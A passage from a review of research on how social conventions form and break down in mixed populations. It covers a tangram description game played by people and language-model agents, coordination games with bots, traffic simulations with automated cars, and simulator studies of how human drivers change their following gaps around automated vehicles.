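2. Both partners saw the same tangram, which never changed, and each wrote one English sentence describing it.
3. Each then saw the other's sentence and a score for how similar the two were.
4. The score set their pay for the round, from a loss of one yuan to a gain of two.

The score came from a program that turns each sentence into a list of numbers, so that sentences with similar meanings get similar lists. The score depended only on how similar the players' descriptions were, so two players who both called the figure a teapot would do well even if it looked nothing like one. Players knew that some of their partners might be AI agents, but not how many or which.

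Chen and colleagues measured agreement as the average similarity between all the players' final sentences. Compared with the all-human group, agreement was 8% higher with three agents in the group, 23% lower with eight, and 14.5% lower with 12. With 18 agents and six people, it was slightly higher than in the all-human group.

The result is striking, but it comes from only one group for each share of agents, with 24, 21, 16, 12 and 6 people in the five groups. The statistical tests compare players within these groups, so they can't show whether a second group with eight agents would also have failed to agree. Chance can sway small groups, as it did in the experiments with models alone. Most of the players were probably writing in a second language, since Chen and colleagues recruited them from universities in China, and that may have made them readier to borrow an agent's phrasing. A failed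 round cost at most one yuan, and people might keep their own wording for longer, or give it up sooner, if a misunderstanding had real consequences.

### Adoption and persistence

To explain the pattern, Chen and colleagues tracked two habits. Adoption is how far a player's description moves towards a partner's from one round to the next. Persistence is how similar a player's description is to their own previous one. A group needs some adoption, or everyone keeps their first idea, and some persistence, or there is nothing stable to adopt.

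People and agents both adopted less and persisted more in the second half of the game, as one would expect once a group starts to settle. But people changed much more than the agents. They adopted more in the early rounds, and their persistence later rose more than twice as much. Before anyone had met, two agents' sentences were also far more alike than two people's, because the agents were copies of one model.

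A person in a group with many agents therefore kept seeing nearly the same sentence, round after round. In every group with at least eight agents, people moved further towards the agents' original way of describing the figure than the agents moved towards the people's. With three agents, the reverse seemed to happen, but three are too few to be sure.

Chen and colleagues then changed the agents' prompts in groups with eight agents. In one prompt, they told the agents to imitate their partners, and in another, to keep their own wording.

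The persistent agents lowered agreement by another 10%, although they had more influence on the ideas that survived. This shows a limit to the naming-game results, where a committed third of the group would be more than enough to win over people with short memories. Here a persistent third left the group divided, at least within 40 rounds. This could be because a player in the naming game either uses a name or doesn't, while a player describing a tangram can borrow a word or two from an agent and still see the shape as a rabbit.

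More surprisingly, the accommodating agents did not clearly improve agreement. They had less influence on the group's ideas, yet the group remained about as divided as before, possibly because people hadn't agreed among themselves either. An agent that imitates its last partner passes on whatever that person said, including sentences the group is about to abandon. Making agents more accommodating may therefore protect people's influence over a convention without helping them agree on one.

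When Chen and colleagues replaced the agents with a weaker model, a version of Qwen with 7 billion parameters instead of 32 billion, agreement in the group with eight agents rose from 0.534 to 0.725, on a scale where identical sentences score 1. They think this happened because the smaller model couldn't keep its wording stable from round to round, so it had no consistent influence on people's wording and interfered less as they converged. If they are right, the larger model interfered more because it was better at sticking to its own description. But this result also comes from a single group, and both models are well behind those of late 2026.

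### What the groups agreed on

The groups with three and 18 agents reached similar levels of agreement, but on quite different descriptions. The words that lasted included "rabbit", "sit" and "background" with three agents, and "triangle", "square" and "asymmetrical" with 18.

Chen and colleagues had another language model rate the final sentences from 0 to 1 on several qualities. The score for comparing the figure to something in the real world dropped from 0.80 in the group with three agents to 0.05 in the group with 18. The score for describing it as a whole rather than part by part fell from 0.69 to 0.35, and the score for describing an action, such as sitting or running, fell from 0.39 to zero. Ratings from two other models showed the same trend. Jones and colleagues saw the same contrast between analogies and geometry with a different company's model, so it probably isn't specific to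 Qwen.

As the number of agents grew, their influence appeared in the vocabulary before the ideas. Chen and colleagues took each word that lasted to the end and checked whether people or agents were using it when it first appeared, then did the same for clusters of similar descriptions. They scored the agents' influence on words and ideas, adjusting for the numbers of people and agents so that 50% means equal influence per head. With eight agents, the score for words was 61%. The score for ideas works out to about 36%, so each agent had less influence on ideas than each person, on average. With 18 agents, the score for ideas was 100%.

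In this game, a geometric description worked as well as calling the figure a rabbit, provided that everyone used it. It might work less well outside the game. Chen and colleagues argue that a list of shapes is harder to remember, and harder for a newcomer to learn, than a short analogy. They didn't test this with newcomers, but the long geometric descriptions in Jones and colleagues' mixed pairs did coincide with poor understanding. A group can therefore score well on agreement and still settle on the less useful of two conventions.

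The people in the group with 18 agents were also less happy with the final description than those in the group with three. Afterwards, Chen and colleagues showed each person nine of their own rounds and asked whether their partner had been a person or an AI agent, and how willing they would be to adopt the partner's sentence. Other things being equal, people were about half a point less willing, on a five-point scale, when they thought the partner was an AI agent. They were more willing when the sentence was close to their own or to the group's average.

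Chen and colleagues interpret this as resistance to AI agents that gives way under pressure to conform, and warn that hiding which players are AI agents would remove a protection. A simpler explanation also fits the data. Players had to guess who was an AI agent, presumably partly from the sentence, and a stiff list of triangles could both look machine-made and be unappealing in its own right. In the group with 18 agents, people instead preferred sentences they thought came from an AI agent, but that group had only six people.

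### Where the mismatch formula fits

If people and agents each kept to their own convention, a share 2x(1 − x) of meetings would fail, where x is the share of agents. This formula correctly predicts that groups with a middling share of agents agree least, but agreement was lowest when agents made up one third of the group, not one half as the formula predicts. At 75% agents, the formula predicts that more than a third of meetings fail, yet agreement was no lower than among people alone. A few agents also improved agreement, though the formula predicts that they would reduce it.

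The first two failures have a fairly simple explanation. The formula assumes that each side agrees perfectly within itself, but Chen and colleagues' all-human group reached only 0.695. Let h be the average similarity between two people's sentences, g the similarity between two agents' sentences, and m the similarity between a person's sentence and an agent's. Agreement across the group is then roughly

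(1 − x)²h + x²g + 2x(1 − x)m.

If h and g are both 1 and m is 0, this equals one minus the mismatch formula. Suppose instead that h is 0.7, g is 0.95 and m is 0.35. These values are only an illustration, chosen so that agents are more alike than people are.

| Share of agents | Meetings between a person and an agent, 2x(1 − x) | Agreement with these values | Agreement Chen and colleagues measured |
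|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0.70 | 0.695 |
| 12.5% | 22% | 0.63 | 0.751 |
| 33.3% | 44% | 0.57 | 0.534 |
| 50% | 50% | 0.59 | 0.594 |
| 75% | 38% | 0.71 | 0.725 |

The low point now falls below one half, because each added agent agrees closely with the other agents in the group. This is also enough to explain the high agreement at 75%, since a group made up mostly of copies of one model will show high agreement even if the few people in it disagree with each other.

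The group with three agents is the exception. With fixed values, adding a few agents whose sentences differ from people's always lowers agreement. Agreement can rise only if the agents come to write about as much like the people as the people write like one another, or if the people come to agree more. Either would mean that the agents or the people adapted, which the mismatch formula leaves out. Researchers should repeat this condition with many groups before relying on the benefit of a few agents, because chance in a single group would also explain the result.

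### Bots that help and bots that get in the way

A much larger experiment gives some independent reason to think a few machines can help. Shirado and Christakis (2017), in *Locally noisy autonomous agents improve global human coordination in network experiments*, recruited 4,000 people for 230 games on networks of 20 positions. Each player picked one of three colours and could see only the colours of directly connected neighbours. The group won when no two neighbours had the same colour, and the sooner it won, the more everyone earned. The players had to fit their choices together, and every network had several solutions, although neighbours had to choose differently rather than do the same thing.

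Groups made up only of people often got stuck. Each player had picked the best colour given their neighbours' choices, but a clash remained that nobody could remove by changing only their own colour. Somebody had to make a choice that looked wrong locally. In most of the games, the researchers replaced three of the people with simple bots that picked at random a set fraction of the time and otherwise chose the best local colour.

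Bots that picked at random 10% of the time, in the positions with the most neighbours, cut the median time to a solution from 232 seconds to 103. None of the other eight combinations of randomness and position clearly helped. Bots that never picked at random removed some clashes but left people stuck for longer in others, and bots that picked at random 30% of the time unsettled the whole network. The bots that helped also changed how people played with one another, including people who had no bot as a neighbour. In a further 20 games, Shirado and Christakis told players which positions belonged to bots, and the groups solved the problem about as quickly.

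The random moves work like the mistakes in the long-run models of conventions. The result may also be related to what Chen and colleagues found with their weaker model, since in both cases a less predictable machine left the group better off. But the bots helped people find a solution, and nobody tested them on a group that had already settled on a convention. Adding randomness to a car would also be hard to justify.

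Machines can also affect who deals with whom. In *Network Engineering Using Autonomous Agents Increases Cooperation in Human Groups* (Shirado and Christakis, 2020), bots rearranged the connections between people playing a game about contributing to a common good, and cooperation rose from 60% to 79%. Giving something up for others, as the game required, is a different problem from choosing a convention, but how often people run into mismatched conventions also depends on who meets whom.

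Bots modelled on people may not be good partners for people. In *Human-Agent Coordination in a Group Formation Game*, Takko, Monsivais and colleagues (2021) placed 30 players on a network, ten in each of three colours. Players swapped places with neighbours to try to gather their own colour into one connected cluster. They earned points when their cluster reached six players and again when it reached nine, and more points when the other colours' clusters reached nine.

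The 30 volunteers reached the maximum score in all four games they played without bots. They then split into two equal groups, each of which played with 15 bots without knowing it. These mixed groups scored lower and did not reach the maximum within the 15 rounds allowed. In simulations, bot-only groups also did better than the mixed groups. As in Jones and colleagues' experiment, people and bots each did better with their own kind than with the other.

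Takko and colleagues had fitted the bots to the choices of people playing an earlier version of the game with a different goal, where everybody gained from making every cluster as large as possible. So the bots kept asking for swaps, and broke up clusters that were already earning points. They had learned human behaviour correctly but applied it to a game that people played differently. The mixed games also came after the all-human ones in a four-hour session, so tiredness may account for some of the difference. There were only four or five games of each type.

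## What traffic simulations show about mixed rules of the road

Putting keep-left and keep-right cars on the same road would be unsafe, so researchers simulate traffic. Many simulations combine automated cars with human drivers, but few are about conventions. In most, the automated cars keep to the same side as everyone else and differ only in settings such as the gap they leave, how quickly they react, or how much weight they give to other drivers' delays.

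Lewis's definition helps distinguish a difference in convention from a difference in settings. Keeping right is a convention because drivers do it on the condition that others do, whereas a two-second following gap is a setting because a car can keep it whatever gap other drivers leave. Simulations of different gaps can therefore show how automation affects traffic, but not what happens when cars on the same road follow different conventions.

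### Forty drivers on a ring

Hodgson and Knudsen (2003), in *The Complex Evolution of a Simple Traffic Convention*, simulated 40 drivers on a two-lane ring divided into 100 zones. Half drove clockwise and half anticlockwise, and nobody told them which side to use. The drivers took turns, and each turn went like this:

1. The driver looks ten zones ahead and works out what share of the cars going the same way keep left, and what share of the oncoming cars keep to their own left.
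2. The driver checks for a car in the very next zone, on either side.
3. The driver combines this information with habit, a running record of which side the driver has used so far.
4. The car moves one zone forward on the side that scores higher or, with a small probability, on the other side by mistake.

The score is

w₁S(2s − 1) + w₂O(2o − 1) + w₃A(r − l) + w₄GH,

and a positive score sends the car left. Here s and o are the two shares from step 1, and r and l equal 1 if a car is immediately ahead on the right or left. H is the driver's habit, from −1 for always right to 1 for always left. The weights w are the same for all drivers, while S, O, A and G vary from driver to driver and measure how strongly each one responds to each kind of information. Early moves shape habit most.

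When two cars collide, the simulation replaces both drivers with new ones that have random sensitivities and no habits. Drivers whose sensitivities lead them into crashes therefore tend to disappear.

The table shows the share of cars on the more popular side, averaged over 500 moves per car. A value of 50% means no convention formed.

| Chance of a mistake per move | Without habit | With habit |
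|---|---|---|
| 0 | 64% | 98% |
| 1% | 59% | 95% |
| 2% | 58% | 90% |

Hodgson and Knudsen chose the other three weights to work as well as possible without habit, but the drivers still mostly failed to agree on a side, even when they made no mistakes. The drivers couldn't see enough of the ring. Ten zones contain about four cars on average, two going each way, so the local majority is weak evidence about the other 90 zones.

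In longer runs, Hodgson and Knudsen let the drivers see further. With a view of 20 zones, 85% of cars were on the same side without habit. With 30 zones, 98% were, and adding habit didn't improve this. Habit makes up for a short view because it condenses all of a driver's past moves into one number. A driver who has kept left for a long time has probably been among others who did the same, so the habit carries information about cars that are now out of sight.

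### A minority that dodges

Mistakes were the main obstacle to drivers settling on a common side, because one wrong move can cause a crash, which replaces two drivers with new ones who have no habits yet and may cause more crashes. Skill at avoiding crashes was also an obstacle. In one run without mistakes, 18 of the 40 cars kept to the opposite side from the rest and swerved whenever they met oncoming traffic. After the first few moves nobody crashed, so no drivers were replaced and the split became permanent.

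With 18 cars on one convention and 22 on the other, the mismatch formula gives a failure in about half of all random meetings. The split lasted in the simulation because drivers could see a mismatch coming and swerve. It shouldn't last on a road where every mismatch is a crash. The simulated cars also changed sides instantly, and because they moved one at a time, two of them could never swerve into each other. Real drivers on a fast road have neither advantage. A permanent split seems more plausible at walking pace, such as between pedestrians and delivery robots.

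The simulation suggests a problem for cars with a fixed convention, although none of its 40 drivers was automated. Hodgson and Knudsen stress that habit helped only in combination with replacing drivers who crashed. If a company replaced every crashed car with an identical copy, crashes would no longer reduce the number of cars on the wrong side. Human drivers would have to do all the adapting, and in this model the drivers who replace those killed start with no habits.

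### Walkers with no preference

Baek and colleagues simulated pedestrians on a street represented by a grid 100 cells wide and 400 long. Half were heading up the street and half down, and all of them started at once from random positions. A walker steps forward if the next cell is free. If someone is in the way, rule-followers try to step right, while the others try left or right at random. Both kinds of walker try the other side if the first is also blocked. The researchers ran each combination of crowd density and share of rule-followers 1,000 times to see whether the crowd jammed.

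A crowd of only rule-followers jammed less easily than one in which everybody ignored the rule. But a mixed crowd jammed least easily, and the street could take a denser crowd without jamming when 60% followed the rule than when 90% did.

This is surprising if one counts only single encounters. Suppose two walkers meet head on and each steps aside once. They pass if both step to their own right or both to their own left. If a share p of walkers keep right and the others choose at random, the two block each other again with probability (1 − p²)/2. The table compares this rate with the rate in a crowd where the others keep left.

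| Share who keep right | Failures if the others choose at random | Failures if the others keep left |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 9.5% | 18% |
| 60% | 32% | 48% |
| 0% | 50% | 0% |

By this count, the crowd with 60% rule-followers should do more than three times as badly as the one with 90%. In the simulation, though, a failed sidestep delays people only for a moment, and jams have a different cause. Rule-followers going up the street drift towards one wall, and those going down drift towards the other. They start in random positions, so many have to cross the middle to get there. They run into one another and form long, narrow trains, and the crowding around these trains can set off a jam. Walkers with no preference break up the trains, spread people more evenly and push the rule-followers out of the middle sooner. Their randomness helps for much the same reason as the bots' random moves did in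 the colour-choosing game.

Baek and colleagues didn't simulate a keep-left minority, and their results for walkers who ignore the rule don't show that one would help too. Ignoring a rule is different from following the opposite one, as the bottom row of the table shows. A crowd of keep-left walkers still shares a good convention, which a crowd that ignores the rule lacks. Walkers without a preference also have no sideways drift of their own, whereas a keep-left walker going up the street would head for the same wall as the keep-right walkers coming down, which could create new crowding. But some of the rule-ignorers settled into a stable pattern of walking against the main stream on the wrong side, so a keep-left minority might also find room.

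They also caution that the model captures only part of how pedestrians behave. It starts from a disordered crowd, so it doesn't show that people who ignore the rule help a crowd that has already sorted itself into lanes. It also doesn't apply to a two-lane road, where a wrong guess can cause a crash, not just a brief delay.

### Gaps, speed and clusters

Simulations that give automated cars different settings often produce conflicting results about whether automation helps traffic. Lyu, Guo and Roncoli (2026) offer an explanation in *Understanding traffic flow evolution in mixed autonomy traffic*. They fitted a standard car-following formula to more than ten million four-second recordings of one vehicle following another, covering every combination of human and automated drivers. They then simulated single-lane traffic with different shares of automated cars, either clustered or spread out.

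The effect of automation depended on speed. At 10 metres per second (36 km/h), automated cars left longer gaps than human drivers, so fewer vehicles got through. At 20 and 30 metres per second, they left shorter gaps, so more got through. Congested traffic moves slowly, so these cars would add the least capacity on congested roads.

At the lowest speed, a middling share of automated cars reduced the flow further, because an automated car left a relatively long gap behind a human-driven one. If the cars are in random order, an automated car follows a human-driven one in a share x(1 − x) of pairs, which is half the value given by the mismatch formula. This share is highest when half the cars are automated. Clustering reduces the number of these pairs, just as sorting reduces mismatches between conventions, and it recovered part of the lost flow.

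But clustering made traffic less stable. When a car slows down and speeds up again, each car behind it repeats the change, sometimes a little more strongly. In a line of 100 vehicles, an increase of about 1.3% per follower makes the last car's change in speed 3.5 times the first car's. Lyu and colleagues found about this much amplification in the worst 5% of runs at 10 metres per second, when most cars were automated and clustered. The amplification fell to about 1.4 times at 20 metres per second and nearly disappeared at 30.

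Studies that assume cars can communicate and drive in tight groups tend to report gains from automation, while studies of systems already on sale often find long gaps and slow reactions. Lyu and colleagues used recordings of existing cars, which don't coordinate with one another. Much of their high-speed data came from motorways, so the shorter gaps at high speed may be partly due to the road rather than the software.

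*Macroscopic Characteristics of Mixed Traffic Flow* (2026) describes automated cars that learned to drive by trial and error in simulation. They had little effect on road capacity until nearly every car was automated, and even then capacity rose by only 7.5%.

### Cars that put other people's delays first

Some researchers simulate automated cars that accept a delay to save other people time. *Agent-Based Evolutionary Dynamics for Mixed Autonomy Weaving Ramps* (Paul, Wang and colleagues, 2026) models 1,000 vehicles on a short stretch of motorway where cars joining the road cross paths with cars leaving it. Drivers going straight on in the lane beside the ramps can stay there or move over to avoid the merging traffic. Selfish drivers move over too often, which slows everybody down. The altruistic automated cars also count the delay they cause others, so they are more willing to stay.

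As the share of these cars rose, total delay at first stayed the same, then fell, and finally levelled off.

The first altruistic cars had no effect on delay because human drivers offset them. Each altruistic car that stayed made the lane slightly more crowded, so a human driver who would have stayed moved over instead. Delay began to fall only once the altruistic cars outnumbered the human drivers who would have stayed without them, because then no humans were left to move.

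Delay never rose when a middle share of cars were altruistic, but these fleets did take longer to recover from a change in traffic. When the proportion of through traffic in the second lane jumped from 33% to 60%, fleets with at least 70% altruistic cars settled within a few steps, while those with 40% to 50% took 30 to 40 steps.

Altruistic cars can also increase total travel time. *Routing Equilibrium in Mixed-Autonomy Traffic Networks with Altruistic Autonomous Agents* (Yi and Wei, 2026) studied drivers choosing routes through a small road network. Human drivers take the quickest route, and altruistic cars take whichever adds least to everyone's total travel time. In one version of the network, total travel time fell overall as the altruistic share grew. After the researchers changed the travel time on one direct road, the total rose as the share went from zero to about 5%.

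An altruistic car can take a long, empty road to relieve a crowded one. This would save time overall if nobody else changed route. But human drivers switch routes to use the freed space, and they may gain less time than the altruistic cars lose on the detour. Yi and Wei prove that total travel time cannot rise if no route carries more human drivers than before, so the harm depends on how people respond. They also show that altruistic cars make no difference when all routes take equally long on empty roads, and that they never do harm when the network is a chain of junctions joined by parallel roads.

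These cars are in a similar position to the first people to adopt a new convention, though they don't follow a rival convention themselves. They are worse off immediately, and whether anyone benefits depends on what the others do next.

### Who goes first at a merge

Merging is closer to a real problem of convention, because two drivers have to agree who goes first. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *An Evolutionary Game-Theoretic Merging Decision-Making Considering Social Acceptance for Autonomous Driving*, simulated one automated car joining a road with five other vehicles. At each step it plays a game with a neighbouring vehicle:

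| | Other driver yields | Other driver accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| Automated car yields | Both lose time | Other driver goes first |
| Automated car merges | Automated car goes first | Risk of a crash |

Each side's payoff combines travel time and comfort, with a penalty when both yield or neither does. The car uses the replicator equation to find a stable pair of choices, then acts accordingly and watches how the other driver responds. If a driver it expected to yield speeds up instead, the car revises its estimate of how aggressive that driver is and repeats the process.

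In one scenario, the car sped up to try for a gap. The driver behind the gap accelerated half a second later to close it, so the car dropped back and merged in front of a more cautious driver. The car had no collisions in 100 tests of this scenario, while three other methods had collision rates of 0%, 1% and 6%. The tests therefore don't show that it is safer than the best alternative, though its ride was smoother.

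The method doesn't require knowing a local convention in advance, because the car infers each driver's style during the encounter. But Liu and colleagues assume that this style never changes. If many cars used this method, drivers could learn that speeding up briefly makes an automated car back off, and cautious drivers might start doing it too. This change can't appear in a simulation with one automated car and drivers whose styles are fixed.

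### Looking for a peak in the middle

If automated cars and people followed incompatible conventions, crashes should be most common at some middle share of automated cars. The mismatch formula puts the peak at one half, but cars of the same kind can crash into each other too. As with agreement in the tangram groups, the overall crash rate is an average of the rates for two human drivers (h), two automated cars (g) and one of each (m), weighted by how often each kind of meeting happens. It peaks at a mixed share only if m is greater than both h and g. If automated cars are simply better drivers, m will probably lie between h and g, and crashes will fall steadily as the automated share rises.

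Even when the crash rate peaks at some mix of human drivers and automated cars, the peak can be hard to find. Suppose that, per million meetings, two human drivers crash 10 times, two automated cars once, and mixed pairs 12 times. The overall rate peaks at 10.3 crashes per million meetings, when about 15% of cars are automated. That is only 3% above the rate with no automated cars, and a simulation run only at shares 20 or 25 percentage points apart could easily miss it.

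No such peak appeared in the simulations that measured safety at different shares of automated vehicles. In *Longitudinal Safety Analysis For Heterogeneous Platoon Of Automated And Human Vehicles* (2018), ten cars followed a lead car, and the crash rate fell from 0.44 to 0.02 as the researchers raised the automated share in steps of 10 percentage points. *Optimizing Multi-Lane Intersection Performance in Mixed Autonomy Environments* (2025) reports fewer safety violations at every automated share than with human drivers alone. The smallest reduction was 9.3%, at 20% automated, and the largest was 13%, at 40%.

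The least favourable results come from *Impact of Level 2/3 Automated Driving Technology on Road Work Zone Safety* (2025), which simulated cars that sometimes need their human driver to take over. As these cars became more common near roadworks, single-vehicle conflicts became rarer, but conflicts between vehicles and total conflicts both kept increasing, with no peak at a middle share. *Automated-Truck Penetration Shapes Human Drivers' Car-Following Margins Near Motorway Ramps* (2026) tested people in a driving simulator and found no relation between the share of automated trucks and the rate of conflicts.

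The closest thing to a middle peak is the loss of flow at low speed that Lyu and colleagues found, which means delays rather than crashes. These simulations mostly gave automated cars different gaps, reactions or controls, and none gave them a conflicting rule about which side to use or who goes first. Mixed pairs therefore had no special reason to fail, so the lack of a peak is not evidence against the mismatch formula. It does suggest that automated cars that follow local conventions needn't make roads more dangerous on the way to full automation.

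### Simulated drivers who never adapt

In *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic*, Rahmani, Rasouli and colleagues (2026) reviewed how researchers simulate human drivers and found that few simulations let people and automated cars adapt to each other. The most widely used simulators give other vehicles simple fixed rules or replay recorded journeys. As automated cars become more common, however, people may change how closely they follow other cars or which gaps in traffic they accept.

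Fixed drivers are a particular problem for studying conventions, because conventions survive or disappear as people change what they do. If the simulated drivers can't adapt, a mismatch between them and automated cars will persist even if real drivers would easily learn to avoid it. Fixed drivers also can't learn to take advantage of a cautious car, so a simulation could make that car look safer or more efficient than it would be on real roads.

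Human drivers do respond in the two models with altruistic cars, though only by choosing another lane or route, and their response changes the results. If Paul and colleagues had held the human drivers' lane choices fixed, the first altruistic cars would have appeared to reduce delay. Yi and Wei wouldn't have found the harm if they had held routes fixed.

Replacing fixed rules with models trained on recordings doesn't solve the problem by itself. Rahmani and colleagues point out that a recording shows how drivers behaved around the cars that were actually there, while a simulation has to predict how they would behave if one of those cars acted differently. The recordings also come mostly from Singapore and a few cities in the United States and Europe, so they cover only some of the world's driving conventions.

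Simulated drivers could learn, as Hodgson and Knudsen's did in 2003. But modelers would have to decide how fast the drivers learn and from which encounters, which requires data on how real drivers change as the number of automated cars around them grows. According to Rahmani and colleagues, no large dataset of this kind exists.

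## How human drivers change around automated vehicles

Real drivers change their behaviour around automated vehicles, but most traffic simulations leave this out. People who drive near automated vehicles may start pulling out into smaller gaps or following other cars more closely. They may therefore copy behaviour that is safe only for a machine, such as following a third of a second behind the vehicle ahead. People whose own cars help with the steering may stop making room for one another, and so lose a convention they relied on, such as taking turns to give way. The evidence comes from an experiment with small robot cars, several driving-simulator studies and a few field tests with nine to 18 drivers each. Nearly all of it concerns people's first reactions, not habits that develop over months.

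### Robot cars on a one-lane road

Shirado, Kasahara and Christakis (2023), in *Emergence and collapse of reciprocity in semiautomatic driving coordination experiments with humans*, recruited 300 people online and paired them. Each person drove a robot car about 6.5 centimetres long over the internet, watching through its camera. The two cars in a pair started at opposite ends of a one-lane road and had to get past each other. Either driver could swerve off the road to let the other through, but a car off the road lost 75% of its speed. A driver's bonus for each round started at $1.50 and shrank until the car reached the far end, and a crash left both drivers with nothing. Each pair played ten rounds.

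Let b be a driver's benefit from a clear road, and c the loss from swerving. Each entry in the table is the payoff to the driver who picks the row.

| | Other driver goes straight | Other driver swerves |
|---|---|---|
| Driver goes straight | 0 | b |
| Driver swerves | b − c | b − c |

Game theorists call this game chicken. In a single round, each driver does best by doing the opposite of the other. Over many rounds, a pair can do well by taking turns going straight. If b is 100 cents and c is 40 (numbers chosen only for illustration), drivers who take turns average 80 cents a round, while drivers who both always swerve get 60 each. Taking turns is a convention between two drivers because a driver who went straight on the other's turn would crash, and because more than one pattern works. Drivers sometimes swapped roles every round and sometimes every two rounds.

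Some of the cars had automatic steering, which swerved at the last moment if the driver hadn't. With it, two drivers who both went straight did not crash, and each earned b − c*, where c* is the cost of the automatic swerve. If b is 100 cents and c* is 30, a driver facing someone who goes straight earns 70 cents by also going straight and 60 by swerving. Against someone who swerves, going straight earns 100 cents and swerving earns 60. Because going straight always earns more, a driver whose turn it is to swerve has no reason to, even though the pair would still earn more by taking turns.

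Other cars had automatic braking, which stopped the car once when it got close to the other car and left the drivers to work out who should move. In half of the pairs, drivers could also send each other two fixed messages, "Go ahead." and "Thank you!" The table shows the share of rounds in which pairs were taking turns. Each figure is based on 15 pairs.

| Equipment on both cars | Without messages | With messages |
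|---|---|---|
| None (manual driving) | 5.3% | 24.7% |
| Automatic braking | 7.3% | 32.0% |
| Automatic steering | 0% | 0% |
| Both | 5.3% | 5.3% |

Drivers with automatic steering approached each other faster and hardly ever swerved before the warning. They sent a message in 15% of rounds, compared with 42% in manual driving, and many messages came too late for the other driver to see.

Automatic steering also significantly reduced collisions, which had occurred in 10.7% of rounds among manual drivers without messages. When both groups could send messages, drivers with automatic steering earned about 65 cents a round, compared with 56 for manual drivers. They also earned more than the manual pairs who took turns. They probably no longer needed the convention of taking turns, because the automatic swerve cost so little that taking turns would not have earned them more. If c* were 15 cents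 in the example above, two drivers who always went straight would each get 85 cents, more than the 80 they would average by taking turns.

The results for cars with both systems are more worrying. These cars stopped, slowed down and only then swerved, which cost more than swerving by hand. Taking turns therefore paid best again, but pairs who could send messages did it in only 5.3% of rounds. Shirado and colleagues suggest that drivers no longer saw getting past each other as a shared problem. Only the results from pairs with messages support this explanation, because manual drivers without messages also took turns in 5.3% of rounds.

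In a follow-up with 30 of the pairs, the researchers switched automatic steering on or off after the fifth round. Drivers soon gave way less after it was switched on, but switching it off did not significantly change how often they gave way, how they drove or how often they sent messages. The effect therefore lasted through the remaining five rounds, at most two and a half minutes of driving. Only 15 pairs had the steering switched off, so the experiment could have missed a modest recovery. These pairs also began with automatic steering and had no earlier habit of taking turns to go back to, so the result doesn't show how long a pair would take to restore a convention it once had.

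Both drivers in a pair always had the same equipment and knew it, and neither met a fully automated car. The experiment therefore tested how automation affects conventions between people. In a mixed population, a driver could face a car that always swerves while driving one that doesn't.

### Copying the gaps that machines leave

Most other studies measure the time gap, how many seconds a car is behind the vehicle ahead. Automated vehicles can travel in a platoon, a closely spaced group that coordinates electronically, with gaps as short as 0.3 seconds. At 100 km/h that is about eight metres, too close for a human driver to react in time if the vehicle ahead braked hard.

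The average gap people leave to the vehicle ahead could change for several reasons. If drivers imitate automated vehicles, their gaps should depend on the gaps they see around them, even when they are following an ordinary car. If they exploit automated vehicles' caution, their driving should change mainly where an automated vehicle would have to brake. The average could also shift without any driver behaving differently, because people end up behind different vehicles.

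The clearest evidence of imitation comes from a simulator study, *Driving next to automated vehicle platoons* (Gouy, Wiedemann and colleagues, 2014). Thirty people were asked to follow a lead vehicle along a motorway while platoons drove nearby with gaps of either 0.3 or 1.4 seconds between vehicles. Beside the tighter platoons, drivers kept shorter gaps on average and spent more time less than a second behind the lead vehicle. Imitation is the most natural explanation, because they were following the lead vehicle throughout and weren't relying on a platoon to brake for them. The effect did not carry over from one platoon condition to the other.

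An earlier experiment suggests that drivers imitate short gaps only until they reach their own limit. Gouy, Diels and colleagues (2013), in *Do drivers reduce their headway to a lead vehicle*, also measured the shortest gap that each of 42 drivers felt safe with. Drivers beside platoons with 0.3-second gaps came very close to that limit but did not go below it. This is somewhat reassuring, but a driver so close to the limit has little margin if something unexpected happens.

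Imitation also seems to depend on how noticeable the platoons are. In *The impact of a dedicated lane for connected and automated vehicles* (Razmi Rad, Farah and colleagues, 2021), 51 people drove in a simulator where 43% of the other vehicles were automated and travelled in platoons of two or three. When the platoons were spread across all lanes, people followed other cars about as closely as they did in ordinary traffic. When the platoons kept to a reserved lane, people followed about 0.13 seconds closer and accepted smaller gaps when changing lanes, up to 12.7% smaller when joining the motorway.

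Everyone drove in ordinary traffic first, so practice could explain part of the difference between that drive and the drives with platoons. It doesn't explain the difference between the two arrangements of platoons, because the researchers randomised their order. But they told drivers about the platoons before the drive with the reserved lane, whereas in mixed traffic drivers couldn't tell which cars were automated. So knowing about the platoons may have mattered as much as seeing them. Razmi Rad and colleagues also describe an experiment by Schoenmakers and colleagues in which a barrier partly hid the platoons. Drivers' gaps were only marginally shorter than with no platoons, which suggests people do need to see the short gaps to copy them.

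In the naming game, people learned a new convention from partners they couldn't identify as confederates. These drivers responded to automated vehicles even when they knew the vehicles were automated, but the change was small and the evidence that it lasted is weak. The cases also differ because a following gap is a setting rather than a convention. Drivers may treat the gaps around them as a guide to what is safe, which is dangerous because those gaps are safe only for vehicles that react faster than people do.

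### When drivers only change whom they follow

*Automated-Truck Penetration Shapes Human Drivers' Car-Following Margins Near Motorway Ramps* reports what looks like the opposite effect. In a simulator, 63 drivers each drove up to four trips, with automated trucks as about 20%, 40%, 60% or 80% of the surrounding traffic. As that share rose, drivers went from spending 28.5% of their time following another vehicle at gaps under 1.5 seconds to spending 18.1%.

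People spent more time behind trucks and kept further back from them than from cars, so it isn't clear that the trucks made people more careful.

| Automated trucks in traffic | Following time spent behind a truck | Gaps under 1.5 s, behind a car | Gaps under 1.5 s, behind a truck | Gaps under 1.5 s, overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 8% | 29% | 16% | 28.5% |
| 40% | 16% | 31% | 16% | 26.8% |
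| 60% | 26% | 30% | 11% | 24.7% |
| 80% | 48% | 25% | 12% | 18.1% |

The changes within the two middle columns are too small to distinguish from chance. The researchers therefore attribute the whole fall to a change in whom people followed.

A rough calculation supports most of that conclusion. Across all trips with both kinds of following, people kept gaps under 1.5 seconds for 28.3% of their time behind cars and 13.2% of their time behind trucks. If both rates had stayed fixed, spending more time behind trucks would have lowered the overall figure from about 27% to about 21%, which accounts for roughly six of the ten percentage points. The rest comes from slightly longer gaps behind both cars and trucks when trucks were most common. Those longer gaps could be chance, but they could also reflect a small increase in caution.

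These drivers had no short gaps to imitate, because the researchers set the trucks' desired gap at three seconds. That may explain why the results differ from those of Gouy and colleagues. The experiment also can't separate the effect of automation from that of size, because its trucks were 15 metres long and it had no human-driven trucks for comparison. Earlier road studies cited in the paper found that people followed light trucks and vans more closely than cars. If that also held for automated trucks on real roads, adding more of them would shorten the average gap, again without any driver changing how closely they follow a given type of vehicle.

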